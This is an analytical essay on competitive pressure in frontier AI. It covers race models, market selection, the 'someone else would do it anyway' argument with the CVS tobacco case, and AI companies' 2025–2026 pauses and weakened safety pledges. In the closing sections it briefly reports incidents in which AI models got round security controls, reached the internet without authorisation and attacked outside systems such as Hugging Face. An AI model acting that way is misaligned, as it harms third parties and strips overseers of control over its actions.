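Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are five. Lower enmity makes the race much less dangerous. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the 60% in the table falls to 20%.

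Information can make teams less safe. A team that doesn't know how capable it is chooses at least a moderate level of safety. If it learns that it is weak, it cuts safety to have any chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever another team is close behind. But public information can be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

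This complicates the critics' trust in AI advisers. An adviser who tells an owner how dangerous her AI systems are may persuade her to slow down, but the same adviser can tell her that a rival is two months behind. Other models suggest that secrecy doesn't solve the problem either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that choose how fast to advance over time, and find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, each team chooses only once, so no team can reward a rival for slowing down.

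What an owner loses by holding back also depends on who suffers from a rival's carelessness. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which developers who skip safety steps move faster but risk a setback that hits only themselves. A careful owner could then win because her rival has a setback. This fits a company that loses customers when its product fails much better than it fits a catastrophe for everyone.

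In Gan's own model, three AI companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the stakes of all three. If no catastrophe happens, one company wins a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

In the main scenario, the three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The pace that is best for all three together would take 69 months and carry a 6% chance of catastrophe. If one company adopts that pace alone, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

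By Gan's formulas, a company that slows down alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. If no catastrophe happens, it ends up with a bit less than half of what it could have expected from racing. But when the risk of catastrophe is included, its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because slowing down makes everyone more likely to survive, including the company itself. Executives might find that loss large but tolerable, unless they ignored the risk of catastrophe and considered only the prize they were giving up.

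As in the two-owner game, the outcome depends heavily on how much a lead is worth. If arriving early affects the prize half as strongly, the race takes 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

Gan presents these figures as a scenario rather than a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research, then works out how much a lead must be worth to make this their best choice. If Grace is right that companies may be racing by mistake, a lead could be worth much less than this method implies.

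### Whether markets remove restrained owners

An owner who holds back alone can fall behind competitors and still stay in business. The fear that competition will eliminate such owners altogether is a claim about market selection, and economists have argued about claims of this kind since at least 1950.

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian wrote that profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, however their managers make decisions. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his comparison to a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a firm that happens to behave as if it were maximising its returns will gain resources and grow, while other firms shrink unless outsiders put in money. He concluded that economists can assume firms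 maximise profit, even if no manager consciously tries to.

An industry in which every owner holds back could last indefinitely on Alchian's version, as long as every new entrant holds back too. Friedman's version suggests that an owner whose restraint lowers profit would slowly go out of business.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, tested Friedman's argument in a mathematical model and got the opposite result. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and its owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep as a reserve. An owner who maximises the expected value of the payouts keeps the reserve up to a certain level and pays out everything above it, because saving more would earn too little. Since the reserve never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually use it up. If such a run has a 2% chance of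 happening in any year, the firm has a 13% chance of lasting a century.

Owners who pay out less than they earn on average can build a reserve that keeps growing, and some of their firms never fail. If new firms vary enough in how they behave, after a long time practically none of the survivors are profit-maximisers.

The result is less reassuring for a restrained owner than it sounds, because the survivors in the model give up payouts to keep more money in the firm, whereas an owner who refuses a profitable use of AI has less money coming in. She also has to find investors. Dutta and Radner show that firms which don't maximise profit can raise money if the market rate of return is below what the best firms could pay. If the two are equal, investors fund only the profit-maximisers. A frontier company that needs billions of dollars for data centres is therefore less free to accept lower profits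 than a firm that funds its own growth.

In practice, a business can be much less efficient than its competitors and still survive. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Many of the weaker plants stay in business for years. Syverson's work on ready-mixed concrete suggests one reason. Concrete is expensive to transport, so customers can't easily switch to a better plant far away. Software customers can usually switch easily, so the evidence from factories is only a rough guide to AI companies.

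Market power can protect aggressive owners as well as restrained ones. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may outlast profit-maximisers through "spiteful" behaviour, which lowers its own profit but harms its competitors more. A large AI company might sell its services below cost for this reason. A rival that was only trying to earn a good profit could then fall behind even if it wasn't holding back.

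### Which investors survive

An owner may care more about keeping her wealth than about whether a particular firm survives, since firms come and go. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) studies owners who can grow only by reinvesting what their own firms earn. Such an owner's survival depends on her rate of return and on her patience, meaning how much she values future spending compared with spending now.

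A patient owner can therefore hold back somewhat without her share of wealth shrinking. Suppose she earns 8% a year and spends 1% of her wealth, while her rival earns 10% and spends 3%. Her wealth grows by about 6.9% a year and the rival's by 6.7%, so she gains slightly. This works only while rivals spend more than she does. If a rival's AI-run company reinvests everything at 10%, she falls behind even if she spends nothing. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption has a similar limit, since a group keeps its share only if it saves as much as the others.

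Investors' beliefs also affect whether they keep their wealth. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) considers complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. If investors are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. An investor who thinks an event is impossible will sell claims on it at a low price, and she loses money when it happens and she has to pay out.

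An owner who is right about the danger of human extinction can't profit through this mechanism, because she wouldn't be alive to collect. Owners who underestimate the danger therefore lose no wealth to her. She could profit from being right about smaller disasters, such as an AI failure that bankrupts a few companies, if somebody sold the necessary insurance. Blume and Easley also find that when markets are incomplete, optimists can drive out investors with accurate beliefs. The optimists bid up the price of an asset, so the better-informed investors see little point in saving at that price and spend their wealth while the optimists accumulate theirs.

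### Losing once and losing every year

How long a restrained owner can last depends on whether she pays for her restraint once or every year. Suppose she and a rival start with equal wealth, and she gives up a fifth of hers to close a harmful line of business. If her wealth then grows as fast as the rival's, she will still have 80% as much as the rival ten or a hundred years later.

A lower growth rate does more damage. If her wealth grows by 8% a year and her rival's by 10%, her wealth relative to the rival's falls by about 1.8% a year and halves in about 38 years. She might run her company for her whole career without losing more than half her relative wealth.

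If AI made the economy grow so fast that the rival's wealth doubled every year, and restraint still cut her growth by a fifth, her wealth would grow by 80% a year. Her wealth relative to the rival's would be multiplied by 1.8/2, or 0.9, each year, so it would halve in under 7 years. After 20 years she would have 12% of what the rival has, compared with 69% in the slower economy. The 100% growth rate is only an illustration, since no national economy has ever sustained growth like this.

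When her relative wealth has halved, she is nearly 48 times richer than at the start. She can afford anything whose price hasn't risen as fast as her wealth, and the critics are right that she isn't poor. But her share of the votes shrinks in any company she owns jointly with her rival, and she loses auctions for scarce things, such as land and electricity. This is relative disempowerment among owners, and it is also power concentration if the rival is human.

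A single pause also loses an owner more when growth is fast. If she starts level with a rival and stands still for a year, she ends with 91% of the rival's wealth if the rival grows by 10%, but 50% if the rival doubles. Pausing before growth speeds up loses her less only if she can still speed up when her rival does. If the pause leaves her a year behind on the same path, she will have half the rival's wealth once both are doubling every year.

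The damage also depends on how long the fast growth lasts. Suppose two owners start equally rich, and one grows her wealth by 80% a year while her rival grows his by 100%. If the fast growth ends after five years, she still has 59% of his wealth. After that she falls behind much more slowly, which gives her decades to use what she has kept.

Restraint doesn't always reduce growth by a fixed fraction. If an owner spends an extra 2% of her wealth each year on safety checks that don't slow her business, she grows by 96% while her rival grows by 100%, and her wealth takes about 34 years to halve relative to the rival's. She could afford such checks for decades, even in an extremely fast economy. Requiring a person to approve every important decision could slow her growth far more, because each round of growth would have to wait for that person.

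## Whether someone else does it anyway

An owner who can afford to hold back for decades may still see no point in it, because she expects her rivals to supply whatever she withholds. This futility argument does not depend on her own losses. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi reads Dario Amodei as making it in a January 2026 essay by saying outright that others will go ahead regardless.

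### The scientist and the weapons job

In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country shouldn't do such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks this argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. It is also hard to accept, because a hired killer could say, just as correctly, that somebody else would take the job.

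People sometimes confuse the argument that someone else would do it anyway with the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to count. Glover answers the second claim with a story in which a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel uneasy about this, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm has done a hundredth of it. By this principle, if rivals replace 80 of the 100 units an owner gives up, she can't dismiss the other 20 just because they are spread thinly over many people.

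The principle doesn't help if rivals replace all 100. The philosopher David Lyons objected to the common reply of asking what would happen if everybody took the weapons job. He argued that a fair description of the scientist's choice has to mention the equally qualified person waiting to replace him, and that once it does, the question leads back to the same answer. Leaving out other people's behaviour can produce disastrous advice. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because the others hadn't.

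Glover finds side effects a more promising reason to refuse. The scientist who refuses can look for useful work that his replacement might never have done. His refusal may make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects sometimes reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover calls these spirals, and warns that nobody can tell in advance where one will start. He also admits that side effects can favour taking the job, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and can't find other work.

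Other people refuse simply because they don't want to be the one who does it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. He objects that someone who refuses in order to keep free of guilt may leave other people worse off. He is also doubtful about appeals to fairness. Someone who stops pushing a stalled car makes the others push harder, but staying home on election day gives other voters no extra work. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) replies that shirking may be unfair even when it burdens nobody.

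Side effects are likely to be larger for a frontier company than for an obscure scientist, because the company's rivals watch what it does. They can also be good or bad. If the company shuts down a project, its researchers might turn to safety work, or they might join a competitor and continue the project there.

### How much a market replaces

In an ordinary market, the replacement rate depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1%. Suppose people buy 1,000 units in a market where the elasticity of demand is 1 (ignoring the minus sign) and the elasticity of supply is 2. If the price rises by 1%, buyers want 1% less and sellers offer 2% more.

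A small supplier now withdraws 30 units. Buyers want more than the remaining sellers offer, so the price rises. Once it has risen by 1%, buyers want 10 fewer units and the other sellers offer 20 more, which closes the gap. Total supply has fallen by only 10 units because the other sellers have replaced 20 of the 30, a replacement rate of two thirds.

The same steps work for any numbers. Call the elasticities of demand and supply D and S, the quantity sold Q, the withdrawal W and the fractional rise in price p. The price rises until the drop in quantity demanded, D × p × Q, and the extra supply from other sellers, S × p × Q, add up to W. Total supply therefore falls by D × p × Q, which equals W × D / (D + S), and the replacement rate is S / (D + S).

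Rivals will replace nearly all of the withdrawn AI labour if they can expand at almost no extra cost. But if every data centre is full and a new one takes years to build, they can replace almost none of it until more are built. Rivals may therefore replace much less in the first few months than they do after a few years.

The formula also holds only if the supplier is small. If she provides half of the market, only the other half can expand when she cuts back. S then counts for half as much, and with the same elasticities, total output falls by half of a small cut instead of a third. This matters in frontier AI, where there are few suppliers. Her rivals benefit in either case, since they sell more at a higher price.

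### When a pharmacy chain stopped selling cigarettes

In September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores. It gave up about $2 billion in sales a year, according to Fortune (2015). Smokers could buy the same cigarettes elsewhere, so if the futility argument is right, they should have smoked as much as before.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, tested this by following 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes in the three months before CVS stopped selling tobacco. They counted a household as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months. Of the 185 households that had bought only at CVS, 31% stopped, compared with 19% of those that had bought only elsewhere. The CVS-only households were richer and had bought fewer cigarettes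 before the change. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found them 38% more likely to stop (95% confidence interval 6% to 81%). Households that had used both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than those that had never used CVS, presumably because they were already buying cigarettes elsewhere.

The researchers also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail pharmacy market with three states where it had no stores. Purchases didn't drop immediately, but over eight months smokers in the 13 states bought about five fewer packs each than the comparison predicted. The total reduction was 95 million packs (95% confidence interval 39 to 152 million), which Polinski and colleagues put at 1% of sales. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if five packs were 1% of a smoker's purchases over eight months, the smoker would be buying about two packs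 a day.

If all of the $2 billion came from cigarettes, at an assumed $6 a pack, CVS would have given up sales of about 220 million packs in eight months. If 95 million of those sales disappeared, other shops replaced roughly 57% of the total, though anything from about 30% to 80% is within the study's margin of error. The replacement rate in the 13 states would be lower, because CVS sold some of the 220 million packs in other states.

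There is reason for caution about the result because all of the researchers worked for CVS, which paid for the study and approved the article. CVS also ran a large campaign encouraging people to quit, so the end of tobacco sales may not explain the whole effect. Ali, Neff and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*, offer a check from a federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Using a national telephone survey, they found that attempts to quit rose by 1.1 percentage points more in the counties with the most CVS stores per person than in counties with none. They found no significant effect on whether people smoked every day or only on some days, but that measure would miss a smoker who cut down from twenty cigarettes a day to fifteen.

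In Convenience Store News' *A Year Later, CVS Shares Data on Tobacco Removal*, CVS's chief medical officer explains the fall in sales by saying that most smokers want to quit and people often buy cigarettes on impulse, so removing a convenient shop helps. Few companies that buy AI labour are trying to give it up. If the supplier of the freight company's purchasing system withdrew it, the owner would probably look for another supplier the same day. So if rival suppliers had the computing power, they would probably replace a larger share of the withdrawn AI labour than other shops did of CVS's cigarette sales.

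### How much delay one company can buy

Some dangers of frontier AI depend mostly on when a capability first exists anywhere. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of the next. If it pauses for two months, it still gets there first, and the capability arrives two months later than it would have. If it pauses for a year, the delay is only three months, because the second company gets there first. A pause by the second company alone wouldn't change the date, as long as the leader continued at the same speed. In this simple picture, a company can't delay a capability by more than its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

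Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. It has also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what each step would achieve. The estimates for the waiting periods use two milestones, AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

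| Step | Who has to wait | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, with research continuing | Anthropic | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up AI research | Anthropic | About 2 weeks for automated AI research; about 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | All American frontier companies, if it becomes law | About 2 months for automated AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

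More than nine tenths of the six-week delay disappears even if no rival fills the gap, because Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the model underestimates this delay, but only slightly. Amodei has called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Lifland is right, Anthropic also loses little of its lead in dangerous capabilities, though it may lose sales if its next model reaches customers later.

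The figures for the 14-day wait may overstate what Anthropic can achieve alone. An example run that Lifland links to includes one leading American lab and one Chinese lab. If the model treats the American frontier as a single lab, the estimate assumes that every leading American company waits. If only Anthropic waited, OpenAI or Google might reach the milestones first. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous.

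These are all medians of wide distributions, and the underlying forecasts have changed a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. In November 2026, thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, lower than the group did. A few weeks' delay is small compared with these disagreements, but a model can be wrong about when something will happen and still roughly right about how much a given step would delay it.

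### Followers who need a leader

The rule that a pause can gain no more time than the leader's lead is too pessimistic if the followers depend on the leader, because the pause would slow them too. Followers can train their models on the answers of the leader's models (distillation), copy methods the leader has shown to work, and buy training data cheaply a few months after the leader did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort.

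The research organisation Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average, ChinaTalk reports. ChinaTalk thinks the gap would be 13 or 14 months without distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It relies mainly on an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but IFP estimates that distillation halves it.

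If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects stricter measures, such as limits on computing power, to use up a good part of the American lead but not all of it. A company that slows down alone benefits less from this effect, because Chinese companies can learn from its American rivals, for example from OpenAI's models instead of Anthropic's. The effect would also weaken if American companies managed to stop distillation, because a follower that can no longer learn from the leader has less reason to slow down when the leader does. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

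Some forms of restraint give rivals almost no opening. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. It compared this with a tenfold American advantage in computing power, worth a lead of one to two years. An extra 2% reduces the advantage from 10 to about 9.8, which by the same measure shortens the lead by only three to six days. The argument that someone else will do it anyway therefore has little force against safety testing this cheap, but more against waiting periods, which are meant to slow research down.

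### Whether restraint spreads

Amodei (2026) answers the futility argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that rivals copy good behaviour as well as bad, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this is an upward spiral of the kind Glover described, driven by competition for staff.

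There is some evidence that AI companies will match a competitor's commitments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI soon promised the same. thezvi thinks the companies have only partly kept the promise, letting evaluators in but giving them less access than employees have, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

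CVS is a less encouraging precedent. Three years after it gave up tobacco, none of the other four largest pharmacy chains had followed, according to Ali and colleagues. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and convenience, whereas CVS gave up $2 billion in sales a year. Two cases don't establish a rule, but restraint probably spreads more easily when companies give up less for it. Rivals also have to be able to see that a company is holding back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when its training run was originally due to start or when it actually starts. If OpenAI or Google adopted something like the 14-day wait without a law requiring it, that would be much better evidence for Amodei than the promises about evaluators, because the wait slows down research.

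thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic has to race in order to set an example, and that this makes others race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the world gets a faster race in return for too little safety. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. But he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which thezvi takes as a reason not to lead.

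The dispute depends on the size of two effects that nobody has measured. Suppose Anthropic's example reduces the chance of a disaster from 20% to 16%, but the faster race leaves less time for safety work. If the lost time adds 6 points, the chance rises to 22% and the world is worse off, but if it adds only 2, the chance is 18% and the world is better off.

Amodei's concession also counts against the futility argument. If a leading company makes its rivals go faster, they should go at least a little slower when it holds back, so its restraint can't be completely futile. Restraint achieves little if the rivals would go just as fast without the company, but then thezvi can't blame the company for speeding up the race.

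## What AI companies did when they had reason to slow down

The critics expect people to stop their AI systems if they see a danger in them and are able to stop them, while the defenders expect people to carry on if a rival might otherwise get ahead. The leading AI companies' behaviour between February 2025 and November 2026 gives both sides some evidence. The companies weakened several written promises to hold back, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back in practice, mostly for a few weeks and once for about four months.

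### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the promise from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the new principles by citing a global competition in AI, which they wanted democracies to lead. Google's rivals Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to supply the US military or its contractors.

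In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The clause applies the futility argument, since OpenAI's caution protects fewer people once a rival has released an equally dangerous system.

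In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* describes the policy's first real test, in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards than any before it. The company argued that the policy gave it a commercial reason to finish safeguards on time, because late safeguards would delay the product. But Anthropic alone judged whether it was keeping to the policy, and it could change the policy at will.

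Anthropic had already changed a safety commitment once. Its 2023 policy committed it to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Opus 4 reached the third level before Anthropic had published the detailed warning-sign tests that this commitment covered. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

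In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower duty, which a commenter under *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a piece of fiction on LessWrong, quotes from the new policy. Anthropic must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or has lost its lead.

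Executives at all three companies gave competition as a reason, as the defenders would predict. But a promise that lapses when a rival goes ahead also makes sense in Katja Grace's "safety-or-suicide race", where each player should hold back only if the other does. The executives' actions are better evidence of whether they will hold back while they are still in the lead.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pledge, but it kept them from the general public until June. The wording of a policy is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do.

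Company executives announced or defended all the decisions in the table.

| Decision | Stated reason | Length and outcome | Known cost | Rivals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops weapons pledge, February 2025 | Global competition in AI | No end date | None known | Already supplying the US military or its contractors |
| OpenAI adds clause on rivals' releases, April 2025 | A rival may release a risky system first | No end date | None known | The clause applies only if they act first |
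| Anthropic drops pause pledge, February 2026 | Pausing alone could leave careless companies in front | No end date | None known | No rival bound to pause with it |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February 2026 | Danger of cyberattacks | About four months, then general release | Part of its lead, Amodei says | A Chinese model nearly matched its cyber skills by October |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Break-ins by its models | Several weeks | No figure published | OpenAI also paused some training |
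| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Risks of developing and testing models internally | Two weeks; largest run restarted August 28 | No figure published | Meta released a new open model |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September 2026 | A model gained unauthorised internet access | End date not known | No figure published | Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Missed its planned October release | No figure published | Google announced Gemini 4 two days later |
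| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn 2026, and adopts a 14-day wait | More time for security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January; the wait is an experiment | Possible loss of revenue and lead | OpenAI proposed limits without a date |

The longest delay was for Anthropic's Mythos. In April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to organisations working on cyber defence, because it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially kept entirely from the public. Anthropic released Mythos-class models to the general public in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

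In a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei later listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list also included biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Amodei was defending his record against a critic, and he did not estimate the delay's cost in dollars.

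Four months probably overstates the delay, since Anthropic would have needed some weeks to test the model anyway. The company also seems to have borne the cost easily. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that revenue grew 145% in the second quarter of 2026, although the public couldn't use Mythos for most of that quarter. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter, after the general release. Too much else changed between the two quarters to tell how the delay affected sales, but it clearly didn't do the company severe damage.

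Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers also outlasted the delay. Anthropic did not say until October, about four months after the general release, that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A company can keep working on its next model while it withholds a finished one, so the Mythos delay is weak evidence of what happens to a company that stops training.

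OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so few customers can have noticed the pause.

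OpenAI's later decisions probably hurt it more. In September it halted training of its most capable models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. On September 28 it also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. A month later, the blogger thezvi considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2 of its models. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests that OpenAI lost ground to its closest rival by holding back.

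Along with delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved staff to safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees and was moving over 100 more, including some senior team leaders. Those 100 are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, it postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing it.

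### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay about the delay. According to Yeni Şafak, the company warned in the prospectus that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that took fewer precautions. It also disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports a further warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

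Companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that could go wrong, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expected a large loss. Investors might still worry about delays, because the filing reports that more than 80% of revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But customers may switch to the newest Claude simply because it is available, and many might have kept paying for an older model if no new one had come out.

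As a rough upper estimate, the six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $2.6 billion in a quarter like the third, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. This assumes that revenue would otherwise keep growing by 45% a quarter and that the delay pushes all of that growth back by six weeks, which would make revenue at any later date about 16% lower. The real loss should be smaller because the company kept releasing other models. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford even the upper estimate.

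The same prospectus is more optimistic elsewhere, telling investors that the market would reward safe and reliable AI, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. If that is right, careful companies gain customers and the incentive trap is weaker than it looks. Yet Anthropic also called its safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, a modest share for a company that expects the market to pay for safety.

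### How investors reacted

Investors paid $81 billion for shares in the November 19 listing, the largest ever. They had access to the warning about delays, so it evidently did not deter enough buyers to spoil the sale, though it may have lowered the price. Valuations had slid from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, and Anthropic was by then seeking $1 trillion. But growth had also slowed, AI prices were collapsing and free models were catching up, so nobody can say how much of the fall, if any, came from the safety delays.

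On November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% in the morning. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not think a six-week delay would hurt the company. But the same post acknowledges that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. The rise is also weak evidence because investors had known about a delay of more than a month since October, so the price should already have reflected most of it.

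Investors seem to have reacted differently in September. AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street after Amodei called on September 12 for the whole industry to slow down, according to Dagens PS. Investors may not mind a six-week delay at one company but still dislike the prospect of slower growth everywhere.

### Other reasons to pause

Most of the training pauses followed break-ins or attempts to get round security controls. OpenAI paused in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September after a model reached the internet. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models after the break-ins it disclosed in July. Any company might stop a machine that had just damaged someone else's property, if only to avoid a lawsuit or a new law. These pauses show that executives can stop AI labour,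 but they are weaker evidence that executives will give up a profitable advantage because of a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The summer pauses also overlapped, so neither company was holding back entirely alone. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He also listed less flattering explanations. The companies might want to shut out newcomers or cut wild spending before selling shares, or might have run short of computing power.

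Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay, which makes the delay better evidence of restraint. But part of it served the company's commercial interests. According to the prospectus, the delay's main purpose was to protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, from theft. A thief could run Anthropic's most valuable product without paying for it, so even a company with no interest in anyone else's safety might spend a month preventing the theft.

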